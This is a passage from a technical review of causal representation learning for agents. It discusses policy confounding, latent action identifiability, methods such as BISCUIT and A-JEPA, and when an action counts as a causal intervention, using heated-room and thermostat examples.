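The correction also adjusts only the expected reward of an action. The model of how actions change the patient's state is still an average over the doctors' own choices, and that model matters most for learning what actions do to the world. In a simulated intensive care unit, the policy learned from the corrected model had a return about 1.4% higher than the policy learned from the uncorrected model. The simulation had four recorded health states and two hidden risk levels. The matrix linking their eight combinations to the four possible observations isn't square, so the invertibility assumption can't hold there as stated.

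Both methods also take the recorded state variables as given rather than learning them from images, so neither solves the harder problem of handling an unknown mixing function and hidden confounding together.

### When a habit makes a variable look unnecessary

Misleading correlations can come from hidden causes, but an agent can also create them by always behaving the same way. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and illustrates it with a maze. At the entrance, the agent sees a green or purple signal that tells it which of two goals to reach. A trained agent takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other. Its location then reveals the signal, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly. When ice added to the middle of the maze after training pushed the agent from one path to the other, its performance dropped sharply.

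The agent had once observed everything it needed, but its representation was sufficient only for the states its policy visits, much as A + B was sufficient for predicting the thermostat's usual actions. An encoder that keeps only what improves predictions on the agent's own data may drop the signal, whereas an invertible encoder would have kept it.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) explains that methods which learn from several policies' data are less prone to the problem, because they see the same location reached in different ways. It also proves that the advantage function, a common training signal, helps. This function measures how much better an action turned out than the average for what the agent takes to be the same situation, and its formula gives more weight to rare combinations of state and action. In three simple environments, agents trained with it coped with unfamiliar paths,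 while agents trained on plain action values did not.

This is a partial remedy at best. The agents that failed on the ice had learned with PPO, which normally uses the advantage function too, and Suau finds that details such as batch size can change the result considerably. No weighting can help with combinations that never occur in the data.

### When nobody recorded the actions

Videos of people and robots rarely come with a record of what each actor did. One popular approach, latent action policy learning, infers the actions from the images. An inverse model looks at two successive frames and outputs a code for the change between them. A forward model then reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. If the inverse model can output only a few different codes, they should come to represent actions.

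Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, sets out when they do. A good code depends only on the action, means the same thing in every state, and differs between different actions. Without the second property, code 1 could mean "left" in one part of a video and "right" in another. His theorem guarantees all three for a finite set of actions if:

- the next image is a continuous function of the current one for each action, with no randomness
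- different actions always lead to different next images
- the states in which the agent takes a given action form one connected region
- the regions of any two actions meet.

The training objective pushes each code to be definite. If the models are continuous, a definite code can't jump between values within a connected region, so each action keeps one code throughout its region. Where the regions of two actions meet, the same image has two different successors, and the forward model needs two codes to distinguish them.

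Under a deterministic policy, the agent always does the same thing in the same state, so the current frame already determines the next one. A forward model that can take any form can then predict the next frame perfectly without using the code, and the code may carry no information.

How serious this is depends on the policy. Take a thermostat that switches the cooling fully on at exactly 25 degrees. Frames just below and just above 25 degrees look almost the same, but their successors differ. A continuous forward model can't reproduce that jump without a code, and Lachapelle's condition counts regions that share only a boundary as meeting. His theorem therefore covers this thermostat, even though the thermostat is deterministic. It wouldn't cover one whose "on" and "off" states were separated by a gap in the data. But in practice the evidence would come from the few frames near the switching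 point, and a neural network can imitate a jump with a steep slope.

The assumption of no randomness is harder to accept, because people walk through the background and lights flicker, and the code may capture these changes instead of the action. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear version of the method and connects it to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The code can therefore miss a small change caused by the agent when something else causes a larger one. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) lists remedies that others have tried, including a few recorded actions, measurements of motion in the image, and several camera angles.

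*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) allows randomness and uses differences between people to separate that randomness from their actions. The paper's example is a video of a television that keeps changing channels. Nobody can tell from the video whether the set is broken or somebody off camera is pressing a remote control. But if the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and the viewers affect the television only through the remote control, the difference must come from how they use it.

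For a given current frame o, the chance of each next frame o′ with viewer e is a mixture over the hidden actions:

p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o),

where πₑ is the viewer's policy. One viewer isn't enough. If the next frame shows channel 1 or channel 2 with equal probability, there may be two actions that each select one channel with certainty, or two that favor one channel by 3 to 1. With several viewers, the learner looks for one set of action effects that explains all of them. Of the sets that fit, Schur's method picks the one whose effects differ least from one another, in the sense that they span the smallest volume.

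The theorem guarantees that this choice is correct if the number of actions is known, there are at least as many viewers as actions, and the policies are "sufficiently scattered". With two actions, this last condition requires one viewer who always presses the button in that state and another who never does. Suppose instead that the most extreme viewers press it 25% and 75% of the time, and that the channel changes with probability 0.9 if the button is pressed and 0.1 if it isn't. Their channels then change with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The smallest set of effects that fits is also 0.3 and 0.7, so the learner underestimates what the button does.

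Deterministic behavior is an advantage here, as long as different people behave differently. With a single agent, the variation has to come from that agent's own policy.

The learner recovers the actions in each frame up to a relabeling, which may differ between frames. If the effects vary continuously and the possible frames form a connected set, the same relabeling applies to every frame, and a few recorded actions are enough to identify it. If two actions have the same effect in some state, no method can tell them apart there. Schur proposes a way to train neural networks on this principle but reports no experiments. The assumption that viewers matter only through their actions could easily fail in real videos, where different people own different televisions.

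### Working out what the agent was reacting to

Comparing actions at a fixed state requires knowing what to hold fixed. *CausalWAM* addresses this question for demonstrations with recorded actions. When a robot stacks one block on another, its movements depend on the blocks and the gripper, but not on the tablecloth. A model that predicts future images must also represent the tablecloth, and nothing prevents information about the tablecloth from entering the variables it uses to generate actions.

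The remedy reverses mechanism sparsity by having the learner minimize the dependencies of actions on latent variables, rather than those of latent variables on actions. Under the theorem's conditions, the learner recovers the true causes of the action as a block. The method needs no interventions or structure over time, and it allows the relevant variables to be correlated with the irrelevant ones. But it requires an invertible mixing function, so it can't find causes that are missing from the observations.

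The conditions also require the action's sensitivity to its causes to vary enough between states. A controller that responds to the sum of heater power and temperature violates this requirement, because a rival model can treat the sum as a single variable and so have one fewer dependency. The linear policies in the theorem of Zhang, Guan and colleagues also violate it whenever one control responds to more than one variable.

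In a simulation with 20 latent variables, four of which drove the actions, the variables selected by the method explained 99.6% of the variance in those four. They contained almost no information about the other 16 beyond what the four provide. The number of variables to select was set to four in advance, but a real learner wouldn't know this number. The simulated policy was also linear apart from changes in its overall strength, so it didn't meet the theorem's condition. Recovering the block may therefore be possible under broader conditions than the theorem requires.

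On 17 simulated kitchen tasks, adding a version of this constraint to a large robot model raised the average success rate from 24% to 43%. The robot could still use the rest of the image, so the improvement doesn't show that it acted only on the right causes. A more direct test, on the robot's four best tasks, showed it only the selected parts of the image. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 71% when it saw the whole image and about 25% when it saw an equal number of randomly chosen parts.

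If the block contains everything the agent reacted to, a learner can hold the block fixed and compare what happened after different actions. This works even if the variables within the block are mixed, because fixing the mixture also fixes the variables. The agent's choices must still vary randomly when the block is fixed, so the comparison is impossible for the thermostat with a = z, because z fully determines its action.

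## Actions that take time and have many dimensions

To compare the results of different actions, a learner needs a picture from before each action and one from after it. The comparison is cleanest if nothing else happens between the two pictures, but in that time the sun can come out, people can walk past, and the room can keep warming.

### The ideal pair of pictures

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, prove what a learner could recover from ideal pairs of images. In their model, each latent variable is a function of its causes and its own noise term. The first image shows the system undisturbed. Then either a perfect intervention gives one randomly chosen variable a new random value, or nothing happens. All other noise terms keep their values, and the change spreads to the variables downstream. The learner also sees an image of the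 result, but isn't told which variable the intervention targeted.

In the heated room, the noise term of the temperature is the weather. Write Z̃₁ and Z̃₂ for power and temperature in the second picture. If someone turned the dial, the weather is the same in both pictures, so

Z̃₂ − Z₂ = Z̃₁ − Z₁.

If the air conditioner takes over instead, power doesn't change and Z̃₁ = Z₁. Each pair of pictures corresponds to four numbers, or a point in four-dimensional space, and each equation confines these points to a three-dimensional surface. The two surfaces meet only where nothing changed. The mixing function bends the surfaces but can't merge them, so the learner can sort unlabeled pairs by intervention, which it couldn't do with unlabeled single images.

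As in the earlier argument about the clamp, a perfect intervention makes the target's new value independent of everything in the first picture. If the data include a perfect intervention on each variable, the learner therefore recovers every variable separately, and the graph as well. Brehmer and colleagues tested this on eight simulated datasets, one of which showed a robot arm operating light switches. The better of their two graph-finding procedures found the correct graph for all eight.

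They call the requirement of perfect interventions arguably the biggest mismatch between their assumptions and many real systems, and pairs don't help with soft interventions, as the open window showed. An agent's two frames usually violate the assumption of shared noise as well. If the weather changes between the pictures, the first equation becomes

Z̃₂ − Z₂ = Z̃₁ − Z₁ + (change in weather),

and the pairs spread out from their surface until they fill the space. If the weather changes much less than the dial does, the pairs stay close to the surface and a learner could probably still sort most of them. If the second picture shows completely new weather, the shared noise that made the pairs useful is gone. *Causal Triplet* points out that earlier work often assumed shared noise, and builds its benchmark from images taken before and after an action that affects one or a few properties of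 objects.

### When effects arrive before the next frame

A slow camera causes a different problem. Suppose that time runs in short steps, heater power stays wherever the dial leaves it, and the room is so well insulated that each step adds half of the heater power to the temperature:

Z₁′ = Z₁ and Z₂′ = Z₂ + 0.5Z₁.

During one step, someone raises the power by 1. The table shows how much the next recorded frame differs from the one the camera would have recorded without the action.

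| Camera records | Change in heater power | Change in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | 0 |
| Every second step | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every fifth step | 1 | 2 |

The person did the same thing each time. With the fast camera, the action has one target. With the slower ones, the learner can describe the action as having either two targets or one target whose effect reaches the temperature within a single frame.

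Most theorems about learning from sequences don't allow the second description, because they assume that the latent variables in a new frame are independent of each other given the previous frame and the action. Mechanism sparsity had the same requirement. Suppose each variable receives a random disturbance with variance 1 at each step. With the fast camera, power and temperature in the new frame are independent given the old frame. With a camera that records every second step, a chance rise in power during the first step has already warmed the room by the second, so the two have a conditional correlation of about 0.24. The true variables violate the assumption, but Z₁ and Z₂ − ¼Z₁ satisfy it. A learner that enforces independence would select this mixture over the real temperature.

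One remedy is iCITRIS, which Phillip Lippe and others published in 2023. It allows arrows between variables in the same frame and learns the graph together with the variables. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) compares nine methods and lists iCITRIS as the only one that handles effects both within a frame and between frames. iCITRIS requires knowing which variables each action targeted. The interventions must also cut the target off from its causes within the same frame, though the target may still depend on the previous frame.

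The example shows why the cut helps. Suppose an action sets the temperature just before the camera records, regardless of heater power. Given the previous frame, temperature is then independent of power but Z₂ − ¼Z₁ is not, so the learner can reject the mixture. As with the clamp, opening a window wouldn't be enough, because temperature would still depend on power.

### Separating the action from what follows

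An agent can also isolate the effect of its actions by learning how the world changes without them. *IADD-TR* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) splits each transition into two stages. The action first changes the current state into an intermediate state, and the world then changes that state by the same rule for every action. If the agent sometimes does nothing, the intermediate state at those times is the current state, so the learner can observe the second stage alone. It can then invert that stage to recover the intermediate state from any later state and see what the action did. The theorem requires the second stage to be invertible and the data without actions to cover the states that actions lead to.

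The test used a simulated oscillator whose action changes its velocity. When the training data contained no idle steps, the learner predicted the next state well but the intermediate state badly, with a mean squared error of 4.04. When 40% of the steps were idle, that error fell to 0.011, while the next-state error hardly changed. The correlation between the estimated and true effects of the action rose from 0.35 to 0.97. These numbers come from a single training run. The learner also observed position and velocity directly, so the experiment doesn't address unknown mixing functions. It shows that accurate predictions of the next state are weak evidence that a model has separated the action from its consequences.

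The split also depends on when the action happens. In the heater example, the change in power takes effect only after the first step. A learner with the slower camera would run both steps backwards as if the power had been higher throughout. It would predict a temperature 1 higher but measure one only 0.5 higher, so it would infer that turning up the heater had immediately cooled the room by 0.5.

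### Actions as unknown switches

BISCUIT, which Lippe and colleagues designed for agents, doesn't need to know the targets. The learner has a sequence of images and a record of the action at each step, such as the position of a robot arm. For every latent variable there is a hidden switch, Iᵢ, which depends on the action a and on the previous state z. When it is off, the variable follows its usual mechanism. When it is on, the variable follows a different one, which may still depend on the previous state:

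p(z′ | z, a) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ′ | z, Iᵢ(a, z)).

An action can turn on several switches at once, and the interventions can be soft. The learner has to work out both the variables and the switches, which is possible only if each variable has a distinct interaction pattern. This means that in every previous state, the variable's switch must respond to the action and must not be a copy or the exact opposite of another variable's switch.

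Two mechanisms per variable are enough to solve the rotation problem from the start of this reference. In this example, two variables have independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, and each switch raises its variable's average from 0 to 1. The table shows the averages for the true variables and for a 45-degree rotation of them.

| Switches on | Z₁ | Z₂ | (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 | (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
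| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Each true variable has two possible averages, but each rotated variable has three, which a single on-off switch can't produce. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the number at two, and those just swap the variables or reverse their signs.

With more than two variables, distinct patterns may not be enough. Suppose there are three variables and three actions. One action does nothing, another raises Z₁ and Z₃ by 1, and the last raises Z₂ and Z₃ by 1. All three patterns are distinct. But consider

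Y₁ = (Z₁ − 2Z₂ + 2Z₃)/3, Y₂ = (−2Z₁ + Z₂ + 2Z₃)/3 and Y₃ = (2Z₁ + 2Z₂ + Z₃)/3.

The rival variables Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ have the same independent noise as the true variables. The second action raises Y₁ and Y₃ by 1, and the third raises Y₂ and Y₃ by 1. The rival variables therefore respond exactly as the true ones do, although each is a mixture of all three true variables. The two shifts span a plane, and the rival model is the reflection of the true model across that plane.

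The theorem has two versions, which rule out such cases in different ways. Both use the log ratio of a variable's density with the switch on to its density with the switch off.

- In the first version, this log ratio must be curved as a function of the variable. It is curved if the switch changes the variance of a Gaussian variable. If the switch only shifts the average, the log ratio is a straight line and the condition fails.
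- The second version allows straight lines, but their slopes must depend on the previous state, and in a sufficiently different way for each variable. For K variables, there must be K + 1 previous states at which the K lists of slopes are linearly independent. Lippe and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that hits moving objects, because each object's path depends on its own position and velocity.

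In the example with three variables, the shifts were 1 in every state, so neither version applied.

### How few actions are enough

With Q different actions, each switch produces a string of Q zeros and ones. There are 2^Q such strings. Two of them never change, and a string and its opposite count as the same pattern, so 2^(Q−1) − 1 patterns remain. Four actions allow 7 patterns and five allow 15, so a learner with eight variables needs five actions. In general, the minimum for K variables is

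⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2.

Several earlier methods for sequences with a record of the conditions need 2K + 1, which is 17 for eight variables.

The formula assumes that an action flips the same switches in every state, but many physical actions don't. An arm that reaches to a particular spot moves a cup only if the cup is there. Since the patterns must be distinct in every state, the agent needs other arm positions for other cup positions. Lippe and colleagues note that in the worst case each state requires its own actions, and the agent needs a continuous range of them. The small minimum is therefore realistic for a panel of buttons but not for an arm and a table full of loose objects.

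### BISCUIT on simulated robots

The experiments compared BISCUIT with three other methods that use a record of the actions, including one based on mechanism sparsity. Each score below is the share of variance in a true variable explained by its matching learned variable, averaged over the variables.

| Environment | True variables | BISCUIT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored tiles | 6 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
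| Colored tiles | 9 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Colored tiles, 4 interaction patterns | 6 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Colored tiles, 5 interaction patterns | 9 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| CausalWorld, a robot with three fingers | 7 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| iTHOR, a kitchen | 18, in 10 groups | 0.96 | 0.63 |

In the first environment, an arm touches tiles whose colors are an invertible scrambling of the latent variables. The results confirm that the minimum number of patterns is enough when the assumptions hold.

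The large gap in CausalWorld is harder to interpret. BISCUIT first trained a network to compress and reconstruct the images, then used a separate step to find the variables. The other methods did both at once, and their reconstructions left out the cube and the robot's fingers. Their low scores may therefore be due more to bad image models than to the theory behind the methods.

The kitchen violates several assumptions. BISCUIT separated most of the variables, but it mixed the states of the egg and the plate. Lippe and colleagues suspect this happened because the two are strongly related, since they can't occupy the same place and the agent can pick up only one at a time. Some effects also last longer than one frame. A broken egg slides into the pan over three frames, and a stove flame grows gradually. The theory can cover delayed effects if the learner conditions on several previous frames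 instead of one.

Other effects are too fast, happening within a single frame. If the egg is in the pan when the agent turns on the stove, the egg is already cooked in the next frame. I think BISCUIT can handle this because the click on the stove's knob fully determines whether the stove is on. The model can treat the egg as a second target of the click whenever the egg is in the pan, which leaves no unexplained correlation. In one test, BISCUIT generated a picture of a raw egg over a burning stove, which the simulator never produces. But a model of this kind attributes the cooking to the click, so it would be wrong if the stove came on for some other reason.

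### When a push has a strength

An agent can push a cup gently or hard. Two mechanisms per variable may be enough to describe the push, depending on what the learner knows about its strength.

Suppose the agent records the strength of each push, and a push of strength s raises the cup's average position by s. The position then has as many possible averages as there are strengths, so a single switch can't represent them. The rotation argument also fails, because it relied on the true variables having fewer averages than the rotated ones. If the agent can push two objects independently by any amount, the pairs of averages fill the whole plane and every rotation fits equally well.

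If nobody records the strength of a push and it varies at random, the two mechanisms can be correct. "Pushed" then means one broad distribution of outcomes, and "not pushed" means another. The learner's predictions are less precise as a result. Another problem may arise when one push moves two objects. A harder push moves both the cup and its saucer farther, so their positions are correlated even after the learner knows that both switches were on. That correlation violates the same independence assumption as in the slow camera example.

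CausalWorld is a test of the first case. The record consists of 18 numbers, the robot's nine joint angles in the current frame and the previous one, which together give the speed of the fingers. The effect of a collision on the cube depends on that speed, so no on-off switch can describe it fully. BISCUIT learned switches that roughly meant "a finger is touching the cube". The switches for the individual fingers scored about 50% on F1, which combines false alarms and misses, in data where only about 5% of frames had collisions. Many of the errors came from switches that turned on one frame too early. The method still recovered the variables well, so the two-mechanism assumption doesn't have to hold exactly, although only the state of the cube violated it and the other six variables, all colors, followed it.

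### Actions as continuous inputs

*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) drops the switches and lets each mechanism depend on the action in any way. Its method, A-JEPA, is another joint-embedding architecture. The previous section's results for such architectures recovered the state only up to a rotation. Liu and colleagues prove component-wise identifiability, but their proof requires a demanding condition on the actions.

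The proof compares the log density of the next state under two actions from the same previous state. This difference is a sum of terms that each contain one true variable Zᵢ. In a rival model that also fits, it is a sum of terms that each contain one learned variable. Its mixed derivative with respect to two different learned variables, Yⱼ and Yₖ, must therefore be zero. By the chain rule,

Σᵢ [Δqᵢ′ · ∂²Zᵢ/∂Yⱼ∂Yₖ + Δqᵢ″ · (∂Zᵢ/∂Yⱼ)(∂Zᵢ/∂Yₖ)] = 0,

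where Δqᵢ′ and Δqᵢ″ are the differences between the two actions in the slope and the curvature of the log density of Zᵢ. The learner can treat the second derivatives and the products as 2d unknowns, where d is the number of latent variables. Each additional action gives one more equation. If 2d + 1 actions give 2d independent equations, all the unknowns must be zero. The products are then zero, so no true variable depends on two learned ones.

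For d = 10, the agent needs 21 sufficiently different actions at every state, although they can be different actions at different states. The difficulty is that these actions must change the slopes and curvatures in enough independent ways. The number of actions is rarely the obstacle, since an agent with continuous controls has infinitely many.

Gaussian variables show how strict this condition is. If Zᵢ has mean fᵢ and variance σᵢ² given the previous state and the action, its log density has slope −(zᵢ − fᵢ)/σᵢ² and curvature −1/σᵢ². If actions shift only the means, as in the linear theorem of the previous section, the curvatures never change, so half of the numbers Δq are zero and the condition fails however many actions there are. It also fails if actions change only the variances, because each change in slope is then a fixed multiple of the corresponding change in curvature. An agent's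 actions therefore have to change both the means and the variances. A harder push may well move the cup farther and also make the outcome less predictable, but it would be a coincidence if a robot's ordinary movements did this in 20 independent ways.

BISCUIT's second version covers actions that shift the mean without affecting the noise, which A-JEPA excludes. It can do this because it allows only two mechanisms per variable. Neither theorem covers a robot whose pushes have continuous effects on the average outcome but leave the amount of noise fixed.

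### What happened when the conditions failed

In simulations, Liu and colleagues measured the average rank correlation between each true variable and its learned counterpart. With five latent variables, the theorem requires 11 actions. The correlation rose gradually from 0.86 with 5 different actions to 0.96 with 50. Recovery was worse when the actions changed only the means or only the variances, as the theory suggests. Replacing the Gaussian noise with heavier-tailed noise made little difference. As the researchers removed more of the recorded numbers, so that the images no longer determined the state, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.53. The learned graphs were less accurate than the learned variables, with an F1 score for the arrows of about 0.70 at best.

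Each of these simulated actions stayed fixed for a whole episode of 2,000 samples and couldn't depend on the changing state. They were therefore closer to the environments of the earlier theorems than to a working agent's sequence of movements.

Another result seems to conflict with the theorem. The training objective has one term that rewards accurate prediction and another that spreads the codes out so that they keep information. The theorem requires the second term to have more weight, but in the experiments recovery was poor whenever it did, and best when prediction had 51% of the weight. The second term only approximated the quantity in the theorem, so the weights may not be directly comparable. Either way, the experiments aren't a close test of the theorem's optimum.

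The researchers then used images from four simulated control tasks. In these tasks, five motor commands occurred between consecutive recorded frames, and the model received all five as a single action. Any effect of one variable on another during those five commands therefore happened within a frame, which the theorem excludes. In the runs used to choose the number of latent variables, the correlation was 0.93 for a two-jointed arm and 0.62 for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The difference may be partly because pushing involves contact, which transmits motion within a frame, but the tasks differ in many other ways. To choose the number of latent variables, the researchers also relied partly on the true states, which an agent wouldn't have.

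The image results show that a method can keep information about the true state without separating its variables. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, a separate network could use a rival method's output to explain 98.9% of the variance in the true state, but the correlation between the method's individual variables and the true ones was only 0.49.

Liu and colleagues also trained A-JEPA on videos of three types of real robot and tested it on two others. Its predictions 20 steps ahead explained over 90% of the variance on both new robots, compared with 1% and 52% for the stronger of two alternatives. But each method predicted its own codes, and some codes are easier to predict than others. The test also had no true variables to compare the codes with, so it provides little evidence that A-JEPA found the right ones.

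### Variables with several dimensions

So far each latent variable has been a single number on a line. But the position of a cup has three coordinates, and a joint angle lies on a circle. A proof that works on the line can fail in either case, even with perfect interventions and ideal pairs of pictures.

Brehmer and colleagues give an example with two circular variables, which can be read as the directions of an upper arm, Z₁, and a forearm, Z₂, in a plane. The forearm follows the upper arm, so Z₂ = Z₁ + E, where E is the bend at the elbow. Perfect interventions turn either part to a direction chosen uniformly at random from the whole circle. A rival model has the variables Z₁ and Z₂ − Z₁, the bend, with no arrow between them. Turning the upper arm carries the forearm along and leaves the bend unchanged. Turning the forearm to a random direction makes the bend random too, and independent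 of the upper arm. Every pair of pictures therefore fits both models, and the learner can't tell whether the upper arm's direction affects the forearm's.

The proof fails because rotating a circle doesn't change a uniform distribution on it, so the rival can rotate Z₂ by a different angle for each value of Z₁. The clamp argument relied on a distribution on the line having only two such symmetries. In two or more dimensions there are many, including the rotations of a Gaussian cloud. Brehmer and colleagues conclude that multidimensional variables generally aren't identifiable from such pairs.

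Researchers may then settle for recovering a group of coordinates as a block. Which coordinates belong together depends on what the agent does. In CausalWorld, every touch affects the cube's position, rotation and velocity together. Because these share one interaction pattern, Lippe and colleagues scored them as a single variable.

Actions can also split what a person would regard as one variable. CITRIS, the 2022 predecessor of iCITRIS, learns from sequences with known intervention targets, and its theorem allows an intervention to affect only some dimensions of a variable. The learner then recovers only the affected dimensions as the variable and groups the rest with everything else that no intervention affects. Suppose a robot can slide a cup across a table but can't lift it. The learner's variable for the cup contains its two horizontal coordinates, while the cup's height may be grouped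 with the color of the wall. A second robot that can also lift the cup could recover all three coordinates as one variable, so the two robots might learn different variables from the same kitchen.

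## Deciding which action counts as which intervention

In the heated room example, we treated turning the dial as an intervention on heater power and running the air conditioner as an intervention on temperature. Both choices seem obvious because we know how these machines work. A learner that has found two unnamed variables in a set of images doesn't know this, so it needs another way to match its actions to the interventions in its model. If it chose the intervention that fit each action's results after seeing them, no result could count against the model.

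Jørgensen and colleagues introduce the problem with a dialogue between two characters, Omar and Sofia. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A with its usual mean of 0 and variance of 1. Omar finds an action that sets B to 5, but A is then always 1. Sofia can answer that Omar must have interfered with A as well. If she does, an action counts as the intended intervention on B only if its result matches her prediction.

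Such an answer is sometimes right, since people do disturb more than they meant to, but a model's defender can always give it. For example, in the backwards model of the room, temperature drives the heater and average power is half the temperature. This model failed the clamping experiment earlier because average power stayed at 0 instead of rising to 1 when the air conditioner held the temperature around 2. But a defender can say that the air conditioner changed two mechanisms, because it also disconnected the heater from the temperature and left power at N(0, 1). The backwards model then fits the data perfectly. We could infer the direction from the experiment only because we had already agreed that the air conditioner acts on temperature alone.

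### What makes a prediction testable

The formal version starts with a set of actions, including doing nothing, each of which gives the variables some distribution. It also has a causal Bayesian network that reproduces the distribution that results from doing nothing. An interpretation lists, for each action, the interventions in the model that the action counts as. The list is always empty for doing nothing and may be empty for other actions.

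A model is interventionally valid under an interpretation if, for every action a and every intervention d on its list,

(distribution under action a) = (distribution that the model predicts for d).

A model is therefore valid only relative to an interpretation. If an interpretation left every list empty, every model would be valid, because none would predict anything about actions.

Emulation is a weaker property than validity, and the two are easy to confuse. A causal model emulates a system if, for every action, some intervention in the model reproduces the resulting distribution. This is nearly always possible, because an acyclic graph with an arrow between every pair of variables doesn't rule out any dependency. Any action that changes the distribution then corresponds to replacing some of the mechanisms. With two variables, this works whichever way the arrow points. So the assumption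 that latent variables follow some causal network, with some interventions in it, excludes almost nothing. The substantive assumptions in the identifiability theorems are further restrictions, such as one target per intervention.

### The circular interpretation

The natural interpretation copies the definition of an intervention from the model. An action counts as an intervention on a set of targets J, with new mechanisms qⱼ, if:

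- each target follows its new mechanism given its causes
- every other variable keeps its old mechanism
- the action creates no dependencies that the graph rules out.

Because of the last condition, the distribution under the action is a product with one factor for each variable given its causes. The other two conditions specify these factors, so

pᵃ(z) = ∏ᵢ pᵃ(zᵢ | paᵢ) = ∏ᵢ∉ᴊ pᵢ(zᵢ | paᵢ) × ∏ⱼ∈ᴊ qⱼ(zⱼ | paⱼ).

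The right-hand side is the model's prediction for the intervention, so an action counts as an intervention exactly when that prediction is correct. Under this interpretation, every model that fits the passive data is valid, whichever way its arrows point, and no experiment can refute it.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) point out in *Phenomenological Causality* that to decide whether an action is an intervention on a variable X alone, one has to know whether it affected the other variables only through X. That is a causal question, and interventions were supposed to answer causal questions. Philosophers of causation had already worried about this circularity for years.

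### Four requirements that force the circle

One might hope that a more careful interpretation would avoid the problem. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four requirements that each seem reasonable:

1. **Matching is enough.** If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. **No conflicting labels.** An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different distributions.
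3. **No dependence on the list.** Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeler has chosen to consider.
4. **No new dependencies.** An action that creates dependencies that the graph rules out doesn't count as any intervention.

They prove that, for every action that changes the distribution, only the circular interpretation meets all four.

Suppose an action counts as intervention d. Since the action creates no new dependencies, its distribution is a product of the kind above. The model therefore predicts exactly this distribution for some intervention b, which may replace every mechanism at once. If we add b to the list of interventions under consideration, the action counts as b, because matching is enough. It also still counts as d, because labels don't depend on the list. Labels can't conflict, so the model must predict the same distribution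 for b and d, which means its prediction for d was correct. An action can therefore never count as an intervention for which the model is wrong.

### Interpretations that let data refute a model

An interpretation has to give up at least one of the requirements for experiments to be informative. Giving up only the ban on new dependencies doesn't help in the room example, because an arrow between the only two variables already allows any dependency between them, so both directions would remain valid. Jørgensen and colleagues construct an interpretation that gives up only the independence from the list, but they don't expect it to be useful in itself. Three other interpretations are more promising.

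When only perfect interventions are allowed, an action counts as one if it gives its targets the right distributions independently of their causes, leaves every other variable dependent on its causes (or with its old distribution, if it has none), and creates no new dependencies. Matching an intervention is no longer enough, because an action that matches a soft intervention doesn't count as that intervention.

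Under this interpretation, turning the dial refutes the backwards model. It raises the average temperature to 1, keeps the temperature's variance at 2 and leaves power and temperature dependent. In the backwards model, that counts as a perfect intervention on temperature, for which the model predicts an average power of ½, but the actual average is 1. The air conditioner makes power independent of temperature, so in the backwards model it counts as a perfect intervention on both and does not refute the model.

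The drawback is that the true model can fail too. Suppose somebody turns up the dial and opens the window. Temperature still depends on power, so this counts as an intervention on power alone. The true model predicts an average temperature of 1, but the actual average is −1.5. Opening the window by itself doesn't count as an intervention, so the model makes no prediction about this ordinary action.

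With **single-node interventions only**, an action counts as an intervention on a variable if it gives that variable a new mechanism and creates no new dependencies, whatever else it does. Soft interventions are allowed. Labels can conflict, since turning the dial and opening the window together counts as an intervention on power, on temperature, and on both. A valid model would have to be right about all three, which is impossible, so an action that really changes two mechanisms refutes the model.

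The interpretation can even favor a model whose arrow is the reverse of the one in the process that generated the data. In one example, two binary variables are each 1 half the time and agree 60% of the time. The generating process has an arrow from the first to the second, and there are four actions. Two of them set the second variable to 0 or 1 and shift the chance that the first is 1 to 40% or 60%, respectively. The other two set the first variable to 0 or 1 and turn the second into a fair coin. Every action changes both variables in the generating model but exactly one in a model with the arrow reversed, so only the reversed model is valid. The example is fine-tuned, but an agent limited to these four actions would get correct predictions from the reversed model by treating each action as a change to one variable.

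**The simplest action that does the job.** Suppose a sedentary person wants to know what smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would do to their heart. A study could pay similar people to smoke. If the participants also took up exercise to protect themselves, the study would answer a different question. But the study can't require that only smoking change, because smokers also take breaks and carry lighters, and because the participants' heart health has to be free to change. The exercise seems wrong because it makes the action more complicated than it needs to be. So this interpretation keeps only the simplest of the actions that the single-node interpretation would accept for a given intervention.

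The result depends on how one measures simplicity. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a person who can go to any of six positions, numbered 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions give a reward of +1 and even ones give −1. A model that includes only the side and the reward predicts +1 with probability ⅔ on the left. If the simplest way to go left is to pick a left position at random, the model is valid. If the simplest way is the shortest walk, the person always goes to position 2 and gets −1, which refutes the model.

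Measuring an action's complexity by how many of the model's variables it changes guarantees validity under some technical conditions. But that count comes from the model, so the reasoning is circular again. Avoiding this requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the model.

The table applies the interpretations to the room. Its entries for the simplest-action interpretation depend on the assumptions that doing two things is more complex than doing one, and that the dial, the window and the air conditioner are the only means available.

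| Interpretation | Does the dial refute the backwards model? | Does the air conditioner refute the backwards model? | Do the dial and window together refute the true model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | No | No | No |
| Perfect only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Single-node only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simplest action | Yes | Yes | No |

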